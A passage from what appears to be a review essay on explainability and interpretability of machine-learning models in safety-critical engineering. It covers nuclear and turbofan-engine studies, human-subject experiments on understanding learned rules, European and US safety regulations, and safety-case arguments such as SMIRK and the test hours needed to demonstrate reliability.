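Panczyk and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Myers and colleagues in which the importance scores changed with the list of inputs, although the physics of boiling stayed the same. When Myers and colleagues removed inlet temperature from the inputs of a feedforward network with the same settings, outlet quality and pressure both became more important. Removing outlet quality left the importance of inlet temperature and pressure almost unchanged.

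Rankings can still reveal that a model contradicts well-established physics. For the light-water reactor, control rod position ranked first for every output in both models, as any reactor engineer would expect. If it had ranked last in either, that would have been a good reason to investigate. The models differed on other inputs. In the KAN, a measure of one fuel zone's height mattered more to one output than to any other, but in the feedforward network it mattered less to that output than to almost any other.

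The formulas also weaken Panczyk and colleagues' claim that a KAN's equations don't depend on the random seed and that users can therefore expect consistent importance scores. They report no major changes across several seeds, but they saw small differences between runs with the same seed. Sovrano and colleagues found much larger differences between seeds on simple physics formulas.

### One engine counting down

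Explanations made a similar flaw easier to see in a study of aircraft engines. Kobayashi and Alam (2024), in *Explainable, Interpretable & Trustworthy AI for Intelligent Digital Twin*, predicted remaining useful life, the number of cycles an engine can still run before it fails. A digital twin is a computer model of a real machine that is continuously updated with data.

Kobayashi and Alam took their data from a NASA simulation of 218 turbofan engines whose high-pressure compressors gradually wear out. Each record contains the engine's number, the current cycle, three operating settings and 21 sensor readings. They used only the 223 records from engine number 1, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.

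The researchers trained four models that they considered readable: a decision tree, a sum of several small trees, an explainable boosting machine, and a small neural network. The network is exactly linear within each region of its inputs, so an analyst can read its coefficients for each region.

| Model | R² in training | R² in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Decision tree | 0.9989 | 0.9980 |
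| Sum of small trees | 0.9999 | 0.9977 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.9961 | 0.9054 |

Kobayashi and Alam then explained the models using correlations, importance scores, partial dependence, accumulated local effects, LIME, SHAP and the models' own structure. The current cycle mattered most according to every method. They concluded that this result agreed with engineering knowledge and showed that explainable AI can reveal "the causal mechanisms driving equipment degradation".

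The data did not contain remaining life, so they had to calculate it. They subtracted the current cycle from the last cycle recorded for the engine. With a single engine, the last cycle is a constant, and if the engine has one record per cycle the rule is

remaining life = 223 − current cycle

At cycle 100 the correct answer is 123, whatever the sensor readings. A model can therefore get a perfect score from the cycle number alone, and every sound explanation method should rank it as the most important input. The agreement among the methods shows that they can detect a countdown. The cycle number measures how long the engine has been used and does not cause the wear.

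The rule would not work for the next engine. If that engine broke down after 180 cycles, the rule would still predict another 43 cycles at the moment of failure. A useful model has to learn from the sensors which engines are wearing out faster, and it cannot learn to compare engines using data from only one.

The accuracy scores have the same weakness, because they measure how well each method copies a straight line and can't show which would best predict failures. The boosting machine probably came last because it builds its curves in small steps and can spread one effect over several inputs that change together as an engine ages. Kobayashi and Alam attribute its low score to overfitting, which is consistent with the gap between its training and test results.

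A fairer trial would train the models on some engines and test them on others. Leaving the cycle out of the inputs would also show how much the sensors contribute. Nguyen and colleagues' deletion tests used windows of sensor readings from NASA's simulated engines and came closer to answering the question an airline would ask.

This trial included both halves of Comprehensible AI, and both worked. The readable models used the cycle, and the explanations correctly showed that they did. But nobody asked whether the models should be allowed to use the cycle, which gave away the answer. In the nuclear study, SHAP spread importance over several inputs, so the problem was harder to spot from the ranking. Reading the formula, or simply comparing the list of inputs with the definition of outlet quality, was a more reliable way to find it.

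### Trials that check the physics

Few engineering trials test both explainability and interpretability on the same data. In their literature review, Panczyk and colleagues found several that trained KANs for accuracy alone. The study closest to theirs applied SHAP to KANs and ordinary networks for energy systems, but did not convert the KANs into formulas.

*Integrating symbolic neural networks with building physics* uses four case studies to test whether KANs can rediscover known equations, approximate complicated ones and follow heat transfer over time. It reports success in recovering fundamental equations but difficulties with extrapolation and interpretability. Recovering a known equation is a more demanding test than fitting data, because the result must also be correct physics. It is still easier than an engineer's usual task, because with a new machine nobody has the correct equation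 to check the answer against.

Bagrow and Bongard checked their concrete models by counting the recipes whose predicted strength falls with age. This check requires knowing only that concrete normally gets stronger as it cures, not an equation for its strength.

| Trial | Why | How | Check against physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panczyk and colleagues, nuclear data | SHAP | Formulas | Compared rankings and some formulas with expectations |
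| Kobayashi and Alam, engine life | SHAP, LIME and others | Four readable models | Only a general appeal to engineering knowledge |
| Kadripathi and colleagues, landing gear | SHAP and LIME | – | None, though they knew the simulated faults |
| Bagrow and Bongard, concrete | – | Formulas | Counted predictions that broke a known trend |

Panczyk and colleagues went further than most by writing out the equations that generated the heat conduction data. From these they predicted which two inputs should matter most, and both models ranked those two first. They did not compare the equations with the KAN's formula in detail because the link between them was hard to see.

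SHAP works on any function that can be run, including the calculation that generated the temperatures. Running it on that calculation, with the same baseline and treatment of correlated inputs, would have given the correct attributions for every test case. Comparing the attributions for the KAN and the feedforward network with these would have shown how far each network departed from them, including on the inlet temperature, which the KAN left out.

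## What engineers and operators gain from explanations

The trials on nuclear and engine data compared models with measurements and with physics. Only tests on people can show whether engineers would understand the formulas or make better decisions with the attributions. Most of the larger experiments used students or online participants, so they are indirect evidence about control-room operators.

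### Learning a rule from a machine

Muggleton and colleagues based a trial on Michie's ultra-strong criterion, which requires people to do better with the machine's rule than with the data alone. They invented a chemistry in which some pairs of substances react exothermically, and gave students a list of facts and a few examples. The hidden rule required a link from one substance to the other through an intermediate, the same logical form as "grandparent". A program had learned this relation and expressed it as four short rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic.

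The 43 students knew Prolog well. Of the 22 who first tried to work out the rule themselves, only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After reading the program's rules, they averaged 5.24 on a similar test. Some of that improvement could have come from practice, but the students who read the rules without first trying to work them out averaged 4.33, still far above 1.76.

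In an earlier experiment, 78 students had the most trouble with a program that was short but referred to itself. Only 32 could correctly name its relation, "ancestor", while 54 could name "great-grandparent", which takes eight rules when written out in full. The students always saw "ancestor" last, so tiredness may have contributed. Even so, counting the terms in a pump model's formula is probably a poor way to predict whether engineers will understand it.

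Reading a machine-learned rule can also make people worse at a task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, proposed that a rule helps only if it is simple enough to learn and takes less mental effort to apply than solving the problem from scratch. They tested this with a disguised version of noughts and crosses. For positions that a player can win in two moves, the rule's shortcut is to choose the move that leaves the player with two open pairs and the opponent with none. On these positions, 29 people who had read explanations did better than 29 who had seen only the correct moves (p = 0.028). For wins in one move, where the rule saves no effort, the explanations made no difference. When a rule was too complex, people who had read it did significantly worse than people who had learned alone.

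A 2025 trial by Muggleton and colleagues is closer to maintenance work, although its 144 participants were again laypeople. Each circuit contained one faulty gate, and participants chose which point to test first. A good test splits the suspect gates evenly. With eight suspect gates, a four-four split yields one bit of information, while a one-seven split yields about 0.54 bits.

One group learned from feedback on their answers. Another also read explanations that language models had written from a learned program, and a third read short explanations by experts. Overall, the explanations made no significant difference on circuits or on two related tasks. Among the 56 participants who had done well on their first problem, the experts' explanations improved choices on circuits by about one standard deviation. The language models' longer explanations did not, even though a panel of language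 models had rated them highly. The subgroup result is exploratory and comes from groups averaging fewer than 20 people, so it needs repeating. The mismatch between the ratings and the results gives suppliers reason to be cautious about using a language model's approval as evidence that operators will understand an alarm.

The order of teaching seems to matter too. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) found that people understood more when concepts came in order of increasing complexity.

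### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

Unlike these learners, an operator usually still has the model and has to decide whether to believe it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of this decision in which 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Within each group, half saw the model's coefficients and half saw a black box. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in people's behaviour came from the presentation.

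People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were better at guessing what it would predict, which is good evidence that a small, readable model helps people understand how it works. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input black box followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the people who adjusted its answers.

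The most surprising result concerned an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price was much too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Participants who could see that coefficient could have spotted the problem, yet they stayed closer to the model's price than participants with a black box did. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

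Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In another experiment, they added a note saying the apartment was unusual, and the difference almost disappeared. Participants also corrected the readable model's mistakes better when they had written down their own estimates before seeing the model. A plant could use both remedies, though an operator would have little time to write down an estimate during an alarm.

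A pump engineer would probably notice a strange reading sooner than a layperson would notice a strange apartment, but would also have many more numbers to look at. Professionals can benefit from the right kind of help. In a study cited by Hatherley and colleagues, highlighting helped radiologists find lung lesions. It directed their attention to the case itself, as the note about the apartment did, whereas coefficients direct attention to the model.

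### Misreading a tree

People can also study a readable model carefully and draw the wrong conclusion. Sokol and Vogt report that people tend to mistake the top question in a decision tree for the most important one. In the pump tree with three readings, the top question is about vibration, but the alarm sounds if temperature is high, or if vibration is high and coolant is low. Changing only the temperature switches the alarm on or off in six of the eight combinations of readings, while changing only the vibration does so in two.

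Someone could redraw this tree with temperature at the top without changing any alarms, but a reader who judges a variable's importance by its position would then draw a different conclusion. A technician who makes this mistake might treat vibration as the main trigger and be slow to cool an overheating pump.

Sokol and Vogt also note that working memory holds only about seven items at once. With repeated exposure, people learn to treat a combination of items as a single one. An engineer who has used the same tree for months may therefore take in a whole path at a glance, while a newcomer has to read it condition by condition. Experiments with first-time users may underestimate what trained staff can do with a model.

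### Diagnosing a fouled waterbox

Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research centre, worked with the nuclear operator PSEG on a model for the circulating water system, which pumps cooling water through a plant's condenser. Debris can foul the waterboxes, the chambers at the ends of the condenser, and reduce the plant's power output. The model was intended for analysts who monitor equipment and recommend maintenance, not for control-room crews responding to alarms.

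Agarwal, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption*, describe a single screen for one pump. It showed the model's diagnosis (healthy or fouled), the model's confidence, and the latest readings, such as motor current and temperatures. A chart ranked the readings by their influence on the diagnosis, and another panel showed the loss of power, which affects whether maintenance is worth its cost.

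Two participants each worked through six scenarios, covering both diagnoses at low, medium and high confidence. They thought aloud and chose whether to recommend maintenance or delay it. They chose delay in 11 of the 12 cases. In the other, one participant recommended maintenance when the model was highly confident that the waterbox was fouled. The researchers had expected both participants to recommend maintenance for medium- and high-confidence diagnoses of fouling.

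The participants gave two main reasons for their caution. The model used motor temperatures that they considered useless for diagnosing fouling, and they became more sceptical when those temperatures ranked high on the chart. They also expected the model to reason much as they did. To check it, they wanted to see how the readings had changed over time and what motor current they should expect, but the screen showed neither.

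Agarwal and colleagues treat this mainly as a lack of trust, but it may equally show that the explanation was useful. The chart let the participants see what the model relied on and object to it. Their objection was at least plausible, because the temperature at one end of the motor rises in summer and falls in winter, and a model could use it partly as a proxy for the season. The test did not score the participants' decisions against the true state of the pump, so whether they were right to delay is unknown. There was also no version without the chart, so its effect on their decisions is unknown.

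Agarwal and colleagues also wondered whether people who accept a model only when it matches their own view are trusting the model or themselves. This matters for safety because analysts who believe a model only when they already agree with it can use it to save time, but not to correct their mistakes.

### A redesigned screen and a survey

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a new version with much of what the participants had asked for. Users can see past trends, a 24-hour forecast, and where a current reading falls within the training data, and they can choose between LIME and SHAP explanations. In one example, LIME attributed a diagnosis of fouling mainly to the water's temperature rise between intake and outlet, which was above 14.59 degrees. At an analyst's request, the panel first shows a comparison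 of the plant's own signals, and the explanation appears only when the user selects it.

The new screen also warns users when readings are unlike the training data. Walker and colleagues showed why this is needed using models that predict motor temperature. They trained the models on records in which the water warmed by 15 °F or less, then tested them on records with a larger rise. A random forest's 95% prediction intervals contained the true value 43% of the time for the test readings closest to the training data, and 4% of the time for those furthest away. A chart of influential inputs would not reveal this overconfidence. The apartment experiments suggest that telling users plainly that a case is unusual could help them more than giving further detail about the model.

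Walker and colleagues then presented a simplified version at a conference on nuclear plant controls and collected 32 survey responses.

| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app gave enough information to trust its recommendation | 27 | 5 | 0 |
| The explanation chart made the recommendation more comfortable to accept | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| I would be comfortable deciding without fully understanding the algorithm | 11 | 12 | 9 |
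| I would trust the model over my own conclusion | 7 | 16 | 9 |

Walker and colleagues concluded that people who had enough information to trust a recommendation would probably be comfortable acting on it without understanding the algorithm. The answers only partly support this, since 27 people thought the information was sufficient but only 11 said they would be comfortable. The researchers acknowledged that the respondents probably did not include the analysts who would use the app.

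People's opinions of a model are also weak evidence of how they will use it. In the first apartment experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the small readable model than in the large black box, but they did not follow it any more closely.

Walker and colleagues proposed a further study that would compare maintenance decisions with and without the model's recommendation. It would record speed and accuracy, but its main measure would be how confident participants felt. The rest of the screen would stay the same, so the study would test the value of the recommendation, not the explanation. To test the explanation, researchers would have to remove the explanation panel for some participants and include cases in which the model was wrong.

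In the doctoral thesis *Bridging the Gap*, Amin (2026) also tries to help engineers who know their machines but not machine learning. Amin converts SHAP plots into sentences and into graphics drawn over a pump's performance curve, a diagram that pump engineers already use. Amin then checks the explanations against engineering knowledge, including the laws that relate a pump's speed to its flow and pressure. This check can catch explanations that contradict the physics, but it can't show whether the explanations help engineers make better decisions.

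### Seconds during an alarm, weeks before approval

None of these experiments gave people the same explanation during an alarm and during a certification review, so any conclusion about timing is an inference. But the results suggest that knowing how a model works is most useful to people who have time to study it. A certifier has weeks and needs to predict what the model will do. In the apartment experiments, the small readable model helped people make that kind of prediction.

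Those experiments also suggest that a certifier should not expect to spot mistakes just by reading the formula. Participants could see the price the model put on a bathroom but still missed how it affected the prediction for an unusual apartment. A certifier would do better to run unusual combinations of readings through the model, then use the formula to explain any strange answers. That takes both kinds of knowledge, so "how" is not useful only for certification.

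The trials with noughts and crosses imply that an operator who had to work through a formula during an alarm would probably be better off looking at the pump's own readings. It is more practical to give the operator a short reason for the alarm, the recent trend, and a warning if the readings are unlike the training data. But an operator who has never learned how the model works can't tell from a short reason what will stop the alarm.

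Training is therefore probably the best time for operators to learn how the model works, because they can start with simple cases and become familiar with the rule. Researchers could test this in a simulator. One group of operators would study the rule beforehand and receive short reasons during simulated alarms, while another would receive only the reasons. Some alarms would be false, and some real faults would raise no alarm. The researchers would count how many of the model's mistakes each group caught.

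## What safety rules require and what counts as evidence

Regulators have set rules without waiting for such trials. The binding rules for reactors, aircraft and cars mostly predate machine learning and set conditions for the whole system, such as how often it may fail. Newer texts on AI add duties to explain outputs, usually to the person using the system. None of the main texts requires a model whose calculation a person could redo, so none goes as far as Panczyk and colleagues, who demand both explainability and interpretability.

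### Duties in European law

The broadest binding law is the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. One reason for the law, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, is that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision. Article 13 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use that output properly. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and overrule or stop it.

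Both duties mostly concern why a system produces an output. Annex IV is the part of the Act that comes closest to covering how it does so, by requiring the supplier to document the system's general logic, algorithms and main design choices. A supplier could do that for a neural network by describing its architecture and training, and still nobody could follow how it reaches an output.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws.

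Annex III includes safety components used in running the electricity supply, so an alarm for a European reactor's coolant pump would probably come under the earlier date. Under the new definition, a component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. A model that only predicts when a fouled waterbox will reduce the plant's output probably would not count, because the European Union excluded systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation. A plant could also put its alarm into service before the deadline and keep it without meeting the new duties until it significantly changed the design. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

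Most of the Act, including Articles 13 and 14, does not apply directly to aircraft and cars. Instead, since 27 July 2026, the Commission has had to take the requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it writes aviation and vehicle rules. How much explanation a cockpit system must give therefore depends on aviation rules that Europe has not finished writing.

### Aviation

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it presents as its response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

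In its September conference paper, EASA described transparency and explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs. It said the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. This approach is close to giving each user the information their task needs, and it leaves open whether anyone must be able to follow the model's calculation.

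Much of the framework concerns other kinds of evidence, such as representative data, robustness tests and monitoring in service. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, EASA says it will initially restrict how critical an AI system's function may be and will not let safety-related systems keep learning in operation. Under a provision on software tools, an AI tool may not need qualification if an organisation fully and independently verifies everything the tool produces.

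The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants more than this. It told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Of these bodies, it comes closest to demanding both explainability and interpretability, but "understand or track" is ambiguous because someone can track a network's numbers without understanding them.

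In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and advanced automation in which the human may be remote or absent. Because there may be nobody present to receive an explanation from such automation, its safety has to be shown mostly through evidence gathered before approval.

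Existing software standards do not specify how to gather that evidence. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the gap to a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards in the United States and Europe, have been preparing a joint standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Their August slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

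The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in use, and favours introducing AI in small steps. The roadmap is a non-binding plan. The binding US rule for large aircraft specifies results, requiring that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and not follow from a single fault. FAA guidance interprets "extremely improbable" as about once in a billion flight hours or less often.

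### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's AI plan, published in 2023 and covering the years to 2027, is mainly meant to prepare the Commission's staff to review applications that involve AI. It ranks uses of AI by their degree of autonomy, from offering insights to full autonomy, but sets no requirements for plants. In 2024, the Commission and its British and Canadian counterparts published joint non-binding guidance for developers of nuclear AI. Under this guidance, the care a system needs depends on its autonomy and the consequences of its failure.

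The binding rules are older and more general. Appendix B to Part 50 of the Commission's regulations, as it stood in 2025, required plants to have safety-related designs checked by people other than the designers. The checkers could review the design, use an alternative or simplified calculation, or run a suitable test programme. Only a design review would normally involve following the designer's reasoning. A supplier could argue that tests alone were enough for a neural network, and the dispute would then be about whether the test programme was suitable.

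### Road vehicles

Binding rules for cars rely heavily on tests. The American standard for automatic emergency braking, adopted in 2024, sets track tests with other vehicles and pedestrian dummies, in daylight and darkness, but doesn't require an explanation of why the car braked. UN Regulation 152, which many other countries apply, sets track tests too, and also requires the manufacturer to give the approval authority a simple explanation of the system's functions and how it exercises control. A block diagram that shows the pedestrian detector as a single labelled box might well meet this requirement.

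Voluntary standards go into more detail. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as a camera system that fails to recognise a person carrying a large box. Under ISO 21448, a developer tests the known hazardous situations, searches for unknown ones, and changes the function if too much risk remains. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. It covers safety requirements for the AI component, data management, and the argument that the component is safe enough.

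The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) provides one practical reason to prefer a readable model in any industry. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review the first under existing functional-safety standards. The second needs additional methods to make up for what those standards cannot cover, and no adequate methods are known for the third. A three-question decision tree for a pump would arguably belong to the first class, and a deep network to the second at best.

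| Text | Status | Why | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from 2027 or 2028 | Users can interpret outputs | General logic and design choices |
| EASA's proposed specifications | Proposal | Explanation suited to the context | Evidence about data, development and tests |
| US nuclear quality rules | Binding | No specific duty | Independent check, which may be a test |
| UN Regulation 152 | Binding where adopted | No specific duty | Simple description of the system |
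| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Depends on the developer's argument | Depends on the developer's argument |

### Understanding in a safety case

When the rules let developers choose their evidence, they usually present it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Each claim rests on narrower claims, and the narrowest rest on evidence such as test results. McDermid and colleagues think explanation methods can contribute to the "justified confidence" that a safety case should produce.

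Understanding a model helps engineers find hazards. They traditionally ask how each part of a machine can fail and what would follow. They can ask the same about the parts of a readable model, but a neural network has no parts that correspond to these questions. For example, the pump rule raises the alarm if temperature is high, or if vibration is high and coolant is low. If the vibration sensor sticks at "normal", only high temperature can set off the alarm, so a leaking, shaking pump will get no alarm until it overheats. An engineer can see this from the rule in a minute and add a check on the sensor. With a black box, the engineer would have to think of the stuck sensor first and then simulate it.

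The developer must also justify the training data. For example, McDermid and colleagues say that an automated car's data should cover every type of road junction in the country where it will drive. The people who chose the data should be able to explain their choice. No attribution method can supply this explanation, because it concerns human decisions. Attributions can help check the result, as with the pump model that ignores coolant level, but they cannot reveal a type of junction that is missing from the data and nobody thought to list.

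After an accident, investigators can rerun the model on the recorded inputs, alter one reading at a time, and find which change would have prevented the error. They can do this even if they can't see how the model works internally. But they also recommend changes to similar systems, which requires knowing more about how the model works.

Even then, the explanation may have to go beyond the model. McDermid and colleagues point out that explanation methods describe what a model did but do not justify it. Developers decide, for example, how many false alarms to accept in exchange for fewer missed pedestrians. If a car brakes for a life-size picture of a person on the side of a bus, the detector may be working as its developers chose, and the investigator has to ask them why they made that trade-off.

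### A safety case for models that explain nothing

*Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2023) presents a complete safety case for a machine-learning component whose outputs come with no explanation. SMIRK is a demonstration system that brakes for pedestrians in an industrial driving simulator. It detects them in camera images with YOLO, a widely used neural network that divides an image into a grid. For each cell, it predicts boxes that may contain an object, each with a confidence score, and the system then discards duplicate boxes.

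Borg and colleagues define both halves of Comprehensible AI. Interpretability is how well a human observer can make sense of a model. For SMIRK, that observer would be the assessor of the safety case. Explainability is a model's active clarification of its own workings. They acknowledge that SMIRK's models do not explain their outputs, and they build the safety case on other evidence.

They followed AMLAS, a method from the same University of York programme that published Ward's guidance. It starts from the safety requirements for the whole vehicle and derives requirements for the learned component, then for its data. The developers keep separate data for training, for tests during development, and for final verification, and the verification data must not influence the training. They then install the model in the system and test it again under the intended operating conditions. The process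 produces 34 pieces of evidence, from requirements to test results.

Borg and colleagues made three other choices that support the argument. They kept the operating conditions to a minimum, so there was less to cover. They added a detector for images unlike the training data. They tested the braking as well as the image recognition, because testing a model alone misses many safety violations. Anyone can inspect the software and the safety case, which the team counts as "implementation transparency". An assessor can therefore follow how the team built SMIRK, but not how the network recognises a pedestrian.

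The conclusion applies only to a simulator and a very narrow set of conditions, yet supporting it took a large safety case. Borg and colleagues also found that synthetic images particularly limit the value of the negative examples, the images that should not trigger braking. A simulator lacks objects found on real roads, such as windblown bags, statues and reflections, unless somebody adds them.

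Explanations might have helped with a related weakness. If the training and verification images come from the same simulator, a network could learn a quirk in how the simulator draws people and still pass every test, much as the X-ray network learned the word "portable". More images from the simulator would not reveal the problem, but a faithful saliency map might, if it highlighted a pedestrian's oddly sharp outline.

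The SMIRK team also learned that the score used to choose among trained models involves safety decisions, because it sets the balance between different kinds of error. They recommend that the whole team agree on it. Understanding the formula for this score may matter more to an assessor than having a saliency map for every image.

### Safety without comprehension

SMIRK's safety case illustrates a wider view that engineers can show that a system is safe without understanding the model inside it. They can use several methods besides ordinary testing.

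One kind of evidence is formal verification, in which a program proves that a model has some property for every input in a given range. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues applied it to 45 small neural networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. For instance, they checked that when another aircraft is distant and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit. The proof did not require anyone to interpret the networks, and it covered more cases than any test programme could have run.

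The difficulty is stating the property. "Distant and much slower" translates directly into limits on the network's inputs, but no formula defines which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues relied on testing because it is much more mature than formal methods for networks like SMIRK's.

Another method is to have a simple device override a complicated one. A runtime monitor might shut down a pump whenever the pump's temperature passes a fixed limit, regardless of the neural network's output. Protection against overheating then doesn't depend on understanding the network. Engineers still have to understand the monitor, which is simple enough to make this possible, and know that its limit is right. For a task such as recognising pedestrians, a simple monitor may not exist.

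Redundancy means having several systems that can each do the job. If two detectors each miss one fault in 1,000 and their misses are unrelated, both will miss one fault in a million. If the second detector misses 10% of the faults that the first one misses, both will miss one in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated.

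Two networks trained on the same pump records would probably share blind spots too, since the records lack the same rare faults for both. Attributions are useful here because they can show that both networks depend mainly on one vibration sensor, in which case engineers know that the networks are not independent backups. Differing attributions are weaker evidence for independence than shared ones are against it, because both networks could still fail on the same unfamiliar fault.

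### Three billion hours

Testing alone has a limit that simple arithmetic can show. Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the testers need enough failure-free hours to bring this chance down to 5%:

t = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a failure rate of one in a billion hours, the required test time t is about three billion hours, or 342,000 years. If the system fails once during the test, t rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

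The next table applies the failure rates in aviation guidance for major, hazardous and catastrophic failures to 100 hypothetical copies of a system running day and night.

| Highest acceptable rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 hours (major) | 300,000 | 4 months |
| One in 10 million hours (hazardous) | 30 million | 34 years |
| One in a billion hours (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

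Testing can therefore be enough for less critical functions, which makes EASA's initial limit on criticality sensible. Testing can also be enough for a system that acts only when called on. Showing that a plant's emergency system fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 successful trials.

Running enough test hours is infeasible for the most critical functions, and the problem is somewhat worse than the table suggests. The hours count only if the test conditions match those in service, and retraining the model restarts the count. A simulator can run faster than real time, but any mistake in it affects every simulated hour. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed that after t hours without a failure, and with no other evidence, the chance of surviving another t hours is only about even.

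Ordinary aircraft software can't pass this test either, and certifiers don't require it to. Under DO-178C, the main standard for such software, they don't assign a failure rate to a program. They rely on how engineers developed it, which for the most critical software includes tracing the code to requirements and testing every decision in it. People can review the code and say what each part is for. Aviation therefore already accepts a kind of comprehension as evidence where testing isn't enough, but a trained network lacks this evidence.

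### Whether understanding can fill the gap

For a small readable model, understanding can replace some of the testing. The pump tree uses three yes-or-no readings, so an engineer can check all eight possible cases and see what the tree will do without using statistics. Showing whether its rule is right about pumps still requires records or experiments.

For larger models, understanding mostly helps engineers decide where to test, which can still greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose they establish that an aircraft controller can fail dangerously only when two of its sensors disagree, which happens once in 100,000 flight hours. To meet the target of one dangerous failure in a billion hours, the controller may then fail in at most one in 10,000 of those disagreements. About 30,000 simulated disagreements without a failure would support that at 95% confidence, instead of three billion flight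 hours without one.

The argument then depends on the word "only". If the engineers are 99% sure that word is correct, and the failure rate would be one in a million hours if they were wrong, the 1% of doubt alone contributes an average of one failure in 100 million hours. That is ten times the target rate, no matter how well the 30,000 trials go. Attributions cannot justify the word, because they describe cases already tried. A proof could justify it, as could a formula short enough to check throughout its range.

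In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) show how to quantify this sort of confidence. They consider a complicated system backed up by one so simple that it may contain no flaws. The chance that both fail on a given demand is at most the complicated system's failure rate multiplied by the chance that the simple one has any flaw. These can be multiplied because freedom from flaws is a property of the whole program and does not vary from one demand to the next.

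At a nuclear plant, the complicated system could be a neural network that misses one pump fault in 1,000, a rate that 3,000 trials could support. The simple system could be a readable trip rule. If engineers who have checked the rule's logic put the chance of any flaw at 1%, the two together miss at most one fault in 100,000, as long as the sensors work and the rule is meant to catch the fault in question. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 trials. The 1% is still a judgement, so an assessor would have to examine the reasons for it as closely as the test results.
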